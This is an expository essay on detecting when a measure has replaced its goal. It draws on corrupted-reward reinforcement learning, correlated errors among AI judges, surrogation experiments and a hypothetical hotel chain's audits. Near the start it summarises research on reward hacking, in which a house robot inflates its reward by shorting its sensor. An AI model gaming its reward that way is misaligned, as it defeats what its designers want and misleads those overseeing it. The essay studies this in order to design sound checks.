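*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies AI systems, called agents, that learn from rewards for what they do. The agent moves among a finite set of states. Each state *s* has a true reward R(*s*), a number from 0 to 1 that represents what the designers want. The agent sees only an observed reward, which is corrupt if it differs from the true one. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

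Normally the agent learns the reward of a state only while in that state. The robot can check the value of the shower only by standing in it, where the sensor fails, so no other reading contradicts an inflated one. Everitt and colleagues compare this with *decoupled* learning, in which the agent can learn about one state from another, for instance by hearing stories about it or receiving a careful human evaluation. Let O(*s*, *s′*) be the reward of state *s′* as the agent observes it from state *s*. If *s* is not corrupt, every reading available there is true, so O(*s*, *s′*) = R(*s′*). If *s* is corrupt, readings from it may be false.

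Their example has two states, *s₁* and *s₂*, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. From both states, the agent observes that *s₁* is worth 0 and *s₂* is worth 1. If either value were false, both states would be corrupt, but the agent knows that at most one is. It can therefore conclude that the true rewards are 0 and 1.

Now suppose that each state reports only on itself. The agent reads 0 in *s₁* and 1 in *s₂*. These could be the true rewards, if neither state is corrupt. The true rewards could also both be 0, if the reading in *s₂* is too high, or both be 1, if the reading in *s₁* is too low. The agent can rule out only a true reward of 1 in *s₁* and 0 in *s₂*, because that would require both states to be corrupt.

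| What each state reports on | Readings from *s₁* | Readings from *s₂* | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Only itself | (0, –) | (–, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses the term *partial identifiability* for cases where several rewards fit the same feedback equally well. A hotel chain has this problem when each hotel surveys its own guests at the front desk, because head office can't tell whether a score of 9.2 is honest or coached. If managers also spent nights in each other's hotels, head office would have a second assessment of each hotel.

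Everitt and colleagues prove a general version. Let *q* be the largest number of states that could be corrupt, and suppose the agent can travel from any state to any other. It can then learn every true reward in a finite expected time if each state *s′* meets at least one of two conditions:

- The agent can observe the reward of *s′* from a state that is known to be safe, meaning not corrupt.
- The agent can observe the reward of *s′* from more than 2*q* states.

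A reading from a safe state is enough because it is true. Otherwise, at most *q* readings are false, so with more than 2*q* viewpoints, more than *q* readings are true. The true readings all agree, so the majority is right. If one state may be corrupt, this requires three viewpoints. The example above had only two and succeeded because they agreed. If they had disagreed, the agent would have known that one was corrupt but not which one.

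The limit on corruption is essential. For any world, we can replace every true reward R(*s*) with 1 − R(*s*) and change the corruption so that the observed rewards stay the same. An agent that reports only on its current state will have the same experiences in both worlds, so it will behave the same way. If it earns a total true reward of G over *t* steps in the original world, it earns *t* − G in the reversed one, so no strategy can do well in both. Everitt and colleagues show that if every reward and every corruption is possible, any strategy's worst-case shortfall is at least half that of the worst strategy. Adding viewpoints does not remove this difficulty, because without some assumption about corruption, a world with no corrupt states looks identical to one in which all states are corrupt in a consistent way.

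Merely knowing that the measure may be wrong doesn't help much. Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward. If it learns about each state only from that state, and two or more states may be corrupt, then in some otherwise easy environments it does as badly as an agent that pursues the highest observed reward. A chain whose managers all agree that the survey has flaws could be just as stuck if the survey is their only source of information.

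Everitt and colleagues warn that their limit on corruption suits faulty sensors better than human misjudgement, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to a panel of people. But it does identify what an investigator needs from a panel, which is either a member whose judgement is already known to be sound or a majority whom the measure has not misled.

### When a judge shares the mistake

Judges who look at a case directly still have to bring their own idea of the right answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, model an AI judge that marks answers without an answer key. They assume that it works out its own answer to each question, then approves the candidate's answer if the two match. The model has two main quantities:

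- *c*, the judge's competence, is the probability that its own answer is right.
- *ρ* (rho) is the probability that, when the candidate is wrong, the judge has arrived at the same wrong answer.

The AUC, or area under the curve, measures how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher mark than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

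The formula takes only a few steps. The judge approves a right answer with probability *c* and a wrong one with probability *ρ*. It ranks the pair correctly if it approves the right answer and rejects the wrong one, which has probability *c*(1 − *ρ*). It ties if it approves both or rejects both, which has probability *cρ* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *ρ*). Adding the first probability to half the second gives

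AUC = (1 + *c* − *ρ*) / 2.

Suppose each question has four options and the judge is right 60% of the time, so *c* = 0.6. If its errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, it shares any particular wrong answer with probability 0.4 / 3, or about 0.13. The AUC is then (1 + 0.6 − 0.13) / 2, or about 0.73. But if the judge is drawn to the same mistakes as the candidate and *ρ* rises to 0.6, the AUC is (1 + 0.6 − 0.6) / 2 = 0.5. The judge is just as competent as before on the questions the candidate gets right, and its approval now carries no information. (Both figures can be 0.6 because *c* enters the formula through the questions the candidate gets right and *ρ* through those it gets wrong.)

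Raising such a judge's competence does not help if the shared errors rise with it, since *c* = 0.9 and *ρ* = 0.9 also give an AUC of 0.5. A judge who is right only 40% of the time, but whose errors are spread evenly, has a *ρ* of 0.2 and an AUC of 0.6, and so is better for checking a particular candidate. Independence without competence is also worthless, because a judge who guesses among four options has *c* = 0.25 and *ρ* = 0.25, which again gives 0.5.

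Chen and colleagues tested the competence side of the model. They used a program that improves an AI system's written instructions, and a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet marked the resulting answers. Its marks did not affect which instructions the program kept. On research mathematics questions with five options, Sonnet solved 26.7% itself, barely above the 20% expected from guessing, and its AUC as a judge was 0.49. On factual questions with free-text answers, it solved 56.7% and its AUC was 0.74. Both AUCs compare only answers to the same question, because otherwise a judge could score above chance by recognising easy questions without reading any answers.

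The evenly spread case is the model's upper limit, and four of the five combinations of task and judge stayed below it. The exception was Claude Haiku on graduate-level science, at 0.79 against a predicted limit of 0.69. Chen and colleagues had only one answer per question there, so they could not remove the effect of question difficulty. Seeing a candidate's reasoning may also have helped Haiku more than Sonnet.

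In a small follow-up, judges decided which changes to accept. The judge that had passed the AUC test accepted no harmful changes but rejected 44% of the useful ones. The judge that had failed on mathematics accepted half of the harmful changes, and the system scored 0.24, compared with 0.35 when changes were accepted at random. Each result comes from two or three runs.

The model covers tasks with a single right answer, where the judge has no marking guide or outside evidence. Chen and colleagues note that checking can be much easier than solving if, for example, the judge only needs to confirm the units or one step of a proof. Most judgements about service or care fall outside this scope. This is partly helpful, because a manager with a poor idea of good service can still tell from a dated photograph that nobody changed the sheets. *JuryProbe* (2026) applies the same idea to AI judges of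 factual claims, sending approvals with a high risk of shared error to be checked against evidence.

### How much agreement among AI judges is worth

Chen and colleagues did not measure *ρ* directly in their experiments, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) provides evidence that judges share mistakes. It used language models to mark one another's answers and checked those marks against the correct answers. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer. Judges overstated accuracy most for models from their own provider or family.

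Developers often respond by using a panel of different models. To see what this achieves, let *n* be the number of judges and *r* the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The panel then provides about as much independent information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

separate judges. As *n* grows, this approaches a ceiling of 1/*r*. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation on the main dataset was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.18 and no number of similar judges could have been worth more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent judges would have been expected to do this less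 than once. When the panel was unanimous, it was still wrong 9.1% of the time.

Kohli's panel included older models such as GPT-4o, but stronger models don't seem to solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each was right on 91–93% of one set of comparisons. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three worth about 1.4 independent judges, and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. Adding judges of the same kind also does little. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models were worth only about two independent votes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), copies of one small model had error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, and going from one copy to five raised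 accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Choosing members for their differences works better. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker open ones, whose errors had little to do with those of the leading models. This raised the panel from the equivalent of 1.88 independent judges to 3.83. Li and colleagues improved small panels by replacing one or two of the most accurate judges, which duplicated each other, with judges that ranked 15th or lower, and accuracy also rose slightly. But the most independent panel isn't always the most accurate. In Hossain's study, the three leading models reached 93.3% accuracy by majority vote, while the mixed panel reached 91.5%. That difference matters to someone who wants the most right answers overall, but an investigator checking whether a measure has gone wrong cares mainly about the cases where the measure and its usual judges would fail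 together.

People may be less alike than models. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. The comparison favours people, however, because the answer key was the human annotators' majority answer, so a misreading shared by most of them counted as correct. Using human answers as the key can also make AI judges look worse than they are. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different type of AI judge, but could not determine how far this reflected shared training, over-literal reading or disagreement among the human raters. Because agreement alone can't resolve such questions, *JABER* (2026), a method for combining human and AI labels, allows for two explanations whenever judges agree, either that the label is correct or that the judges share a bias.

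### Five colleagues trained on the same score

Suppose the hotel chain asks five managers, who all learned the job from the same survey, to review stays that scored 10. Each manager approves of a stay 80% of the time when the service was good, and just as often when it was bad and the score was wrong, because they learned to look for the things that produce a 10. In Chen's formula, *c* and *ρ* are both 0.8, so each manager's AUC is 0.5.

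A majority vote does not improve on this. Even if the managers never confer and their remaining differences are random, a majority of the five will approve of about 94% of the good stays and 94% of the bad ones. With fifteen such managers, the majority approves of 99.6% of each. The larger panel looks more certain, but head office still learns nothing from its verdict. Counting dissenters doesn't help, because on average one manager in five dissents whether the stay was good or bad.

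The corrupted-reward theorem leads to the same conclusion. If the survey has misled all five managers, *q* is 5 and a reliable majority needs more than ten viewpoints. Adding five managers with the same training raises *q* to 10 and the requirement to more than twenty, because each new manager adds one viewpoint but raises the number required by two.

A single outsider can do more. A retired housekeeper who left before the survey began might approve of 70% of the good stays and 30% of the bad ones. The housekeeper would wrongly reject more good stays than the managers do, but would have an AUC of 0.7. Head office should record the housekeeper's verdict separately, because in a vote of six the managers would usually outvote it.

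The percentages in this example are invented, and a real investigator would have to estimate them. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out how accurate judges are and which mistakes they share. For the hotel chain, these could be stays that scored 10 even though the maintenance log shows the room had no hot water. The investigator would give each judge the guest's account of the stay, without the score or the log. A dozen such stays would usually be enough to tell a judge who approves of 80% of them from one who approves of 30%.

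## First test: can practitioners recognise a better measure?

The first test is harder than spotting an obvious failure, such as a stay without hot water. The hotel chain gives its managers a second measure of good service alongside the survey, without telling them which is which, and checks whether they can tell when the second measure is more accurate.

### Setting up the choices

Suppose the chain has sent unannounced inspectors to its hotels for a year and wants to know whether their reports track good service better than the survey does. The inspection is the *alternative measure*, a rival proxy that a tester uses to see whether judges can tell if it is more accurate. The tester pairs up hotels and keeps only the pairs that the two measures rank differently. For example, the survey ranks hotel A ahead of hotel B for March, while the inspectors rank B ahead. The tester drops the other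 pairs because a manager who judges service by what the survey measures would give the same answer as a manager who understands service.

For each pair, the tester prepares a file containing guests' descriptions of their stays, the maintenance logs and the housekeeping records. The tester removes both scores, the hotels' names and any letter in which a guest mentions a rating. The file ends with two unlabelled assessments in random order, one that A gave better service that month and one that B did. The manager chooses the one they think is more accurate.

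The managers judge particular hotels because, like Nguyen's academics, they may sincerely value service in general and still judge every case by the score.

Some managers may pass only because they resent the survey. Such a manager may have learned what earns a high score, such as a welcome drink and a chatty receptionist, and may pick whichever hotel has less of it. If the survey is usually wrong in the chosen pairs, this manager will usually be right. The tester therefore adds a decoy, a measure already known to be worse than the survey, such as a ranking of hotels by lobby size. In pairs where the survey and the decoy disagree, a manager who can recognise accuracy will mostly side with the survey, while one who merely dislikes the survey will side with the decoy.

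The tester also asks the managers to explain their choices, preferably after they have made all of them, because having to explain each choice before making the next might restore some of the judgement the test is meant to measure. In Bentley's experiment, experienced chess players bet on unfinished games on someone else's behalf, and some explained their bets. When they later bet for themselves, those who had given explanations were less likely to mistake the measure for the real state of the game.

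Two coders who don't know which choices were correct then sort the explanations by whether they appeal to anything besides the survey score. "Three guests at B waited until midnight for a working lock" does, while "A's guests would give it a 9" only predicts the score. "The receptionist at A reminded everyone about the survey" is also circular, though less obviously, because the reminder matters only if the survey does. For each explanation, the coders should ask whether it would still be a reason to prefer one hotel if the chain had never run a survey.

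The managers' explanations deserve less weight than their choices. A manager with good judgement may choose correctly but say only that B "felt better run", and an articulate one may give a convincing reason for a guess. Explanations are most useful for interpreting mistakes, since they can show whether a manager misread the maintenance log or ignored it.

Finally, the tester gives the same files to people who have not worked under the survey, such as new recruits from another trade or retired staff who left before it began. If they choose well and the managers don't, the files contained enough evidence and the managers failed to use it. If both groups do badly, the files may not have contained enough evidence, so the tester can't conclude anything about the managers.

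### Scoring forty disagreements

Suppose the tester has 40 pairs of hotels on which the survey and the inspection disagree, and later outcomes have shown which hotel in each pair gave better service. A guesser will be right about 20 pairs on average. The standard error, which measures how far a guesser's total typically strays from that average, is √(40 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.2 pairs. A manager who is right about 30 pairs is about 3.2 standard errors above chance, and a guesser would do that well about once in 900 attempts. A manager who is right about 18 is 0.6 standard errors below chance, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

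The total can still mislead, because it depends on how often each measure was right. Suppose the outcomes favour the inspection in 28 of the 40 pairs and the survey in 12. The tester also has 20 pairs on which the survey and the decoy disagree, and there the outcomes favour the survey in 16. Four kinds of manager would get these results on average:

| How the manager chooses | Right in 40 survey–inspection pairs | Sides with the survey in those 40 | Right in 20 survey–decoy pairs |
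|---|---|---|---|
| Judges service correctly three times in four | 30 | 16 | 15 |
| Always rejects the survey's verdict | 28 | 0 | 4 |
| Always reaches the survey's verdict | 12 | 40 | 16 |
| Guesses | 20 | 20 | 10 |

On the main pairs, the manager who always rejects the survey looks almost as good as the one who can judge service, but the decoy pairs clearly separate the two.

A score of 18 can also come from a consistent standard rather than from guessing. Suppose a manager sided with the survey in 20 of the 28 pairs where it was wrong and in 10 of the 12 where it was right. That makes 8 + 10 = 18 correct choices, no better than chance. But the manager sided with the survey in 30 of the 40 pairs, which is as far from chance as 30 correct choices would have been. This manager has a consistent standard that mostly agrees with the survey, even though the manager never saw the survey's results.

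To reach this conclusion, the tester has to check separately whether the manager favours the survey in the pairs where it was right and in the pairs where it was wrong. Counting the wrong choices that agree with the survey isn't enough, because most of a guesser's mistakes would agree with it too. The survey was wrong in 28 pairs, so a guesser would wrongly side with it in about 14 of them and wrongly reject it in only about 6 of the other 12.

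Wrong choices that follow the measure are the main sign of goal substitution in this test. They suggest that the manager has learned to look in a file for whatever produces a high score and takes that to be good service. But the files may have contained a lot about welcome drinks and little about plumbing, in which case anyone would have chosen the same way. If a newcomer in the comparison group gets 30 right from the same files, against the manager's 18, the gap is about 2.7 standard errors, so neither chance nor uninformative files is a likely explanation.

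Forty pairs are too few to detect a modest ability. A manager who is right 60% of the time will average 24 correct choices, only 1.3 standard errors above chance, and will often look like someone guessing. With 100 pairs, the same manager would average 60, which is two standard errors above chance. Asking ten managers about the same 40 pairs is not the same as testing 400 pairs, since managers trained on the same survey tend to make the same mistakes. A result near chance should therefore count as a failure to detect the ability, especially if the test was small.

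### How the tester knows which measure is better

The test needs a way to settle particular cases without relying on the survey, the inspection reports or the tester's own judgement. If the tester marks answers by the inspection reports, every manager whose answers follow the survey fails automatically, and the test shows only that managers and inspectors disagree. If the tester relies on personal judgement, a sceptical manager can reasonably ask why that judgement should be trusted over their own.

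One way is to wait and see how many of the March guests later claim refunds, or how many come back within two years. The outcome has to be one that the survey doesn't influence. Bookings by new guests would be a poor choice, because new guests may pick a hotel by its published score. The March guests can rely on their memories of the stay, though price and location will also affect whether they return.

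Companies that run online experiments have a similar problem. They often use a formula called a surrogate index to predict a long-term result from early signs. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) discusses how to check such formulas against experiments that ran long enough to produce the real result, and its warnings also apply to the hotel test. An index learned from an experiment on notifications may be very misleading for an experiment on how items are ranked. Similarly, outcomes from airport hotels may not settle which measure is better for beach resorts. Organisations also choose which experiments to run for longer, and the chosen ones may be untypical, as may the hotels for which the chain happens to have good records.

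Chance can also affect the early sign and the later outcome together. *Evaluating for the long term* explains that if the two are correlated for reasons unrelated to the experiment, groups with a misleadingly high early reading will also tend to have a misleadingly high final result. Suppose a hotel had dirty rooms, but sunny weather in March led its guests to give high survey scores and book again. The return bookings would appear to confirm the scores, although the weather had raised both. Refund claims for broken showers would be less prone to this error than return bookings, because they depend little on the weather.

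Outcomes also take time to arrive, and the relationship between a measure and its target may change in the meantime. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) simulates this. It fits an index on 50,000 past observations in which each unit of the early sign adds 0.5 to the final outcome. Before the new experiment begins, that figure rises by 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4. In the largest case, each unit adds 0.9 but the index still uses 0.5, so it captures only about 56% of the true effect. The early sign is still valid within the new experiment, but the formula for reading it is out of date, which is a simple form of metric drift. Similarly, a hotel tester who established that inspections were better in 2022 would have to check again to know whether they are better in 2026.

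The simulation also shows another way to avoid the circularity. Its right answer is known because it follows from the rules that produced the data. A tester can construct cases with known answers too, for instance by copying a real hotel's file and changing one copy so that guests had no heating for three nights but received chocolates and a handwritten note. If the chain's past data show that chocolates raise survey scores, the tester knows both which copy would score higher on the survey and which describes worse service.

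The answers to constructed cases are certain only because the tester chose clear failures, so a manager may pass them and still be unable to judge the close cases that matter for choosing a new survey. Delayed outcomes cover ordinary cases but are noisy. Using both helps to interpret a poor result. A manager who does well on constructed pairs and badly on real ones may still know what good service is but find it hard to recognise from a file. Preferring the chocolates to the heating is a more serious problem.

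### What experiments on surrogation have found

No experiment in the accounting literature matches this procedure exactly, but several have tested whether people make decisions as though a measure were the thing it represents. In 2012, Choi and colleagues ran two experiments on pay. As they predicted, managers were most prone to surrogation when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategic aim, and less prone when it depended on several measures of the same aim. They explained this using attribute substitution, a psychological theory that people faced with a hard question answer an easier one without noticing. For example, people asked whether customers are satisfied might instead answer what the satisfaction score is. A second measure may help because when the two scores differ, people are more likely to remember that neither is satisfaction itself.

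*The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019) shows how large such an effect can be and how hard it is to interpret. Eighty online workers played the general manager of a town's water treatment plant and chose among nine plans. Plans that saved more money left more microorganisms in the water, though all nine kept water quality within the acceptable range. A consultant warned that the plans might harm quality, and the case noted that poorer water could seriously affect the very old, the very young and the sick. Half the participants received a fixed sum worth $5 for the decision, and the others received 20% of the savings.

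Participants on fixed pay chose plan 4.56 on average (SD 2.47), while those on the bonus chose plan 6.98 (SD 2.32), a large gap of about one standard deviation. Akinyele also told half of each group that the town council was rigid and the other half that it was flexible, which made no detectable difference. But each combination of pay and council description had only 20 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

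Akinyele counts the choices that saved more money as surrogation. But the bonus paid people to make them, so someone who understood water quality could have chosen plan 9 for the money. Akinyele allows for this by saying that managers may surrogate consciously or subconsciously. The conscious kind is gaming under the definitions used for the hotel chain, and Strategic Finance calls it operational distortion. Akinyele could have told the two kinds apart by asking participants afterwards, with no bonus at stake, which of two plans would give the town better water.

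Experiments without a bonus avoid this difficulty. In *Surrogation fundamentals* (Black, Meservy and colleagues, 2022), participants surrogated even though they had no money to gain by following the measure, so gaming is a poor explanation. The same research supports the theory that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the aim apart. If that is right, surrogation can begin as a shortcut, well before anyone has forgotten the aim.

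Black, Kirwan and colleagues (2024), in *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, looked for signs of this effort in the brain. They scanned people reading phrases that named measures or strategic aims. The differences in brain activity resembled those between concrete and abstract words, with measures processed more like concrete words. People who took longer to respond and showed more brain activity surrogated less.

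This last result is an association, so it doesn't establish that slowing down would have helped the people who surrogated. The two signs of effort, longer response times and more brain activity, may not be separate evidence either. Mumford, Bissett and colleagues (2024), in *The response time paradox in functional magnetic resonance imaging analyses*, warn that a brain region that is active for longer can produce the same signal as one that is more intensely active. Unless an analysis accounts for response times, the extra activity may partly reflect how long people took to respond.

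Even so, the finding is a reason to vary the time limit in the hotel test. The tester could give each manager half of the files with a one-minute limit and the other half with no limit. A manager who follows the survey when hurried but judges service well when unhurried can still recognise a better measure, though they seldom do so during a busy shift. If they follow the survey even with no time limit, they are more likely to have lost the ability.

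Bentley's chess experiment comes closest to the full test, because the players finished by betting for themselves. When they bet on behalf of a boss, they might have preferred the objective measure because of how they were paid. When they bet for themselves, ignoring the rest of the position could only lose them money, so those bets were better evidence of what they believed. Chess also makes the test easy to mark. A count of the pieces can favour a player who is about to be checkmated, but the game eventually ends with a result that nobody disputes.

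All of these experiments study people who encountered a measure only recently and briefly. They show that people easily come to treat a measure as the real thing, with or without pay. They also suggest that this tendency is easy to weaken. Choi and colleagues reduced it by letting managers choose the strategy, and *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) found that more flexible measurement systems reduced it under some business conditions. Field studies would need to test whether it is as easy to weaken in someone who has worked under the same score for ten years.

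### Recognising a better measure and acting on the old one

Law schools are the best-studied case. Espeland and Sauder, the sociologists whose work Nguyen drew on, spent years asking people in legal education how they dealt with the *US News* rankings. Inside Higher Ed describes one of their papers, which combined interviews with deans and administrators at 75 law schools, conversations with dozens of prospective students and 15 years of admissions data. Their later book drew on more than 200 interviews, according to GSRA's *Engines of Anxiety* (2016).

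Interviewees expressed a great deal of hostility to the rankings. Leaders of legal education had spoken out against them from the start, and many deans thought they made schools focus on the wrong things. Yet most schools tried to influence their position. ABA Journal's *Law Deans Hate Rankings, but Help Perpetuate Them, Article Says* reports that many schools spent heavily in what the sociologists compared to an arms race, and that an "arbitrary yardstick" became a key element in their decisions. GSRA reports that admissions officers, deans and university presidents became preoccupied with applicants' standardised test scores, because raising them seemed the quickest way to move up the rankings.

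One dean might give a scholarship to an applicant with a very high test score while believing that another applicant would make a better lawyer. A second dean might make the same choice because they think the high scorer is the better prospect by definition. Their admissions figures would look the same, but the first test would distinguish them. Given two anonymous applicants' files and no rankings to worry about, the first dean would choose the applicant they thought would make the better lawyer, while the second would choose the higher scorer.

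The first dean is gaming the ranking if the dean wants the prestige of a higher rank, or acting under compulsion if a fall in the rankings would deprive the school of the applicants and donations it needs to survive. Neither is goal substitution, because in both cases the dean, like the car salesman who coached his customer, can still tell the score from what it is meant to measure.

If *US News* stopped counting test scores, the first dean could give the next scholarship to the applicant who would make the better lawyer. The second dean would carry on as before or adopt whatever the new formula rewarded. Changing the incentives is enough only for the first dean. A change in the formula is therefore a useful natural experiment, because an investigator can see who returns to an older idea of quality once doing so no longer hurts a school's ranking.

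A dean who is hostile to a ranking would not necessarily pass this test. The dean may hate the rankings because the school has just dropped twelve places, without having a better idea of legal education to replace them. Espeland and Sauder's interviews are strong evidence that many deans saw the ranking as separate from quality, which counts against complete substitution, but they are weaker evidence that those deans could recognise a more accurate ranking.

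The evidence from laboratories is more troubling. In *Thinking with indicators* (2017), Müller and de Rijcke drew on three qualitative projects on life scientists in the Netherlands and Austria to examine how performance indicators, such as publication and citation figures, enter into planning a project, organising the people working on it and deciding that it is finished. They found that researchers increasingly assessed and defined the worth of their work by its potential to score well on these indicators. Other standards, such as originality, long-term progress and usefulness to society, received less attention or took on new meanings in relation to the indicators.

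Those two outcomes call for different diagnoses. Suppose one biologist says, "This is the most original idea we have, but it would take six years and my contract lasts three." This biologist gives originality less attention but can still recognise it and say what is lost by following the indicator. Suppose another says, "This is our most original idea, because the top journals would take it." This biologist still uses the word "original", but now uses it to mean that top journals would publish the idea.

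The first test could show how common each case is. A tester could give biologists pairs of old project proposals, chosen so that one led to a paper in a more prestigious journal and the other to work that specialists were still building on fifteen years later. It would be better to judge that later influence by what other laboratories went on to use, such as a technique or a strain of mice, than by citations, which are one of the indicators under suspicion. The tester would have to exclude famous projects and include younger scientists or researchers from industry for comparison.

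Müller and de Rijcke did not set out to measure how often this happens, and three qualitative projects could not have shown it. Their study also doesn't show that any particular scientist lost an earlier standard, because some may have learned the indicators and the job together. But it does make it hard to believe that people who work under a measure always keep their own standard separate from it. Public criticism of a measure doesn't give much protection either. In *Accounting for Impact?*, Rushforth and de Rijcke (2015) studied Dutch biomedicine, where the journal impact factor, an average of how often a journal's recent articles are cited, is one of the most widely used indicators despite many controversies. A scientist can know the objections to the impact factor and still feel that a result is more important once a prestigious journal has accepted it.

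Every dean at a law school might pass the first test while the school's budget rules, job advertisements and annual report all define success as a higher rank. The tester should therefore record each person's result and examine the institution's procedures separately. Otherwise, the deans' results could make the school look better than it is.

### What interviews can hide

Field studies rely heavily on interviews, which can make people's judgement look better or worse than it is.

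The result of this test can look better than it is because respectable members of a profession are often expected to criticise its measures. A dean who has heard colleagues attack the rankings for twenty years can repeat their criticisms fluently and still take a six-place rise as proof that the teaching has improved. The dean may believe the criticisms but never have applied them to the school's own results.

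Caution can cause the opposite error. A dean whose trustees care about the rank may defend it in public but think little of it in private. Espeland and Sauder promised anonymity to encourage openness, and Inside Higher Ed notes that their interviewees included deans who did not discuss rankings publicly. Shorthand can mislead too. A hotel manager who says "we had a terrible month, we dropped to 8.1" may mean that the drop itself was terrible, or may be using the score to refer to three weeks of broken lifts. If the interviewer asks what happened that month and the manager talks about the lifts, the score was only shorthand for the problem.

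Anonymity protects people from their employer, but they may still want to impress the interviewer or think well of themselves. Blind choices reduce that problem, because a manager who cannot see which assessment came from the survey has no obvious loyal answer. Some managers will still try to guess what head office wants. The tester can discourage this by keeping individual results from head office and paying a small prize for each choice that later outcomes confirm. If a manager's mistakes still follow the survey despite the prize, loyalty is a much less likely explanation.

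Interviews are most informative alongside the choices. Suppose one manager calls the survey nonsense but picks the hotel with the higher survey score in 30 of 40 blind pairs, including most of the pairs where that hotel was worse. Another calls the survey the best tool the chain has ever had but picks the better hotel in 30 of 40 pairs, even when it scored lower. Head office should ask the second manager to help design a new survey, though on the interviews alone it would probably ask the first.

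## Second test: can failures still show?

The second test examines whether anyone in the chain's everyday routine still notices when a stay scores well but the service was bad. A manager who picks the better hotel in 30 of 40 blind pairs still knows good service from bad, but the tester gathered the files for those pairs and asked for a judgement, which nobody does in an ordinary month. In normal work, a guest might spend three nights in a dirty room without the manager ever hearing of it.

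### Three explanations for a clean report

Suppose the chain's report for March covers 1,000 stays that scored 9 or 10 and lists no service failures among them. There may have been none. Or perhaps some guests had bad stays, but the staff who could have recorded them never found out because the survey software forwards comments only from guests who score below 7. Or a duty manager may have read a comment about an uncleaned room, seen the 10 beside it and recorded the stay as a success.

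Head office would receive the same report whether managers never saw the failures or saw them and recorded them as successes. In the first case, the managers may have kept their standard of good service but have no evidence to apply it to. In the second, they had the evidence and put the score ahead of it. Only the second case is goal substitution in the full sense, and only if the managers believe what they record. A duty manager who knows that a stay was bad and calls it a success to protect the hotel's bonus is gaming the measure. The tester can often find out whether a manager believes the record by asking in private, with no bonus at stake, how the hotel treated that guest.

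### Planting fifty failures

The tester can't separate these explanations by waiting for failures to turn up, because nobody knows how many there are to find. The tester can remove that uncertainty with a *planted failure*, a case they already know fails on the target property, which they put through the normal process to see whether anyone notices.

Before planting anything, the tester writes down what a failure would look like, and where and by when the chain would record it. For example, the failure might be "a guest asks for the room to be cleaned, and nobody cleans it for two nights", recorded in the duty manager's incident log by the end of the month. Like a statement of purpose, the description must not mention the score.

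Writing this down first stops people from explaining the results away later, for example by arguing that daily cleaning was never part of the service. Sometimes it also answers the question without a planted failure. If incidents can be logged only for stays that scored below 7, a failure in a stay that scored 10 can't appear in the log.

The tester then sends employees from another region to stay as ordinary guests. For 50 of the stays, the tester arranges with the head of housekeeping to leave the room uncleaned for two nights. These guests complain at the desk and in the survey's comment box but still give a 10. Another 50 stays go well and also get a 10. The good stays are necessary because a manager who logged every stay as a failure would catch all the planted failures. Managers should know that head office runs such checks, but not when. This may make them more watchful than usual,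 so the test will tend to overstate how well they normally spot failures. Where a real failure could hurt someone, as in a hospital, the tester should use an actor or an invented record instead.

Suppose the log contains 35 of the 50 bad stays and few of the good ones at the end of the month. The detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. The signal is weaker but still usable, because the log still records most failures of this kind.

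If the log contains none of the 50 planted failures, the detection rate could still be slightly above zero. When managers notice each failure with probability *p*, they miss all 50 with probability (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 5.8%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that managers notice fewer than about 6% of such failures. With ten planted failures, the limit would be 26%, too high to be much use. The calculation assumes that noticing one failure doesn't affect the chance of noticing another, so the tester should spread the failures across many hotels and managers.

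The detection rate also determines how strong the March report is as evidence. If managers notice 70% of bad stays, three bad stays would have produced a blank report less than 3% of the time (0.3³ = 0.027), so the report is good evidence that high-scoring guests were well looked after. If managers notice only 6%, even twenty bad stays would have produced a blank report 29% of the time.

These rates apply only to failures like the planted ones. An uncleaned room is obvious, so managers who miss it will probably miss subtler failures too, but those who catch it may still overlook a receptionist's rudeness. The tester should therefore plant failures of varying severity.

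### What happened to the missed cases

Fifteen of the 50 planted failures were missing from the log at the end of the month. The tester traces each one through the chain's records. Suppose the software filed nine of the comments without showing them to anyone, because the guests had given a score of 10. Duty managers read another four and marked the guests as satisfied. In the last two cases, a duty manager logged the failure and a regional director deleted it.

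For the nine unseen cases, the chain can forward a random sample of comments whatever the score. This wouldn't help with the four cases that managers relabelled, because those managers had already read the complaints. The tester should show them the same files without the score. If they now call the service bad, they can still judge it but were deferring to the score, and the chain could ask them to log each stay before they see its score. If they still call the service good, a new form won't help, and they will need to learn from someone who judges the service independently. The director's deletions look more like gaming, and head office could deal with them by receiving the log directly.

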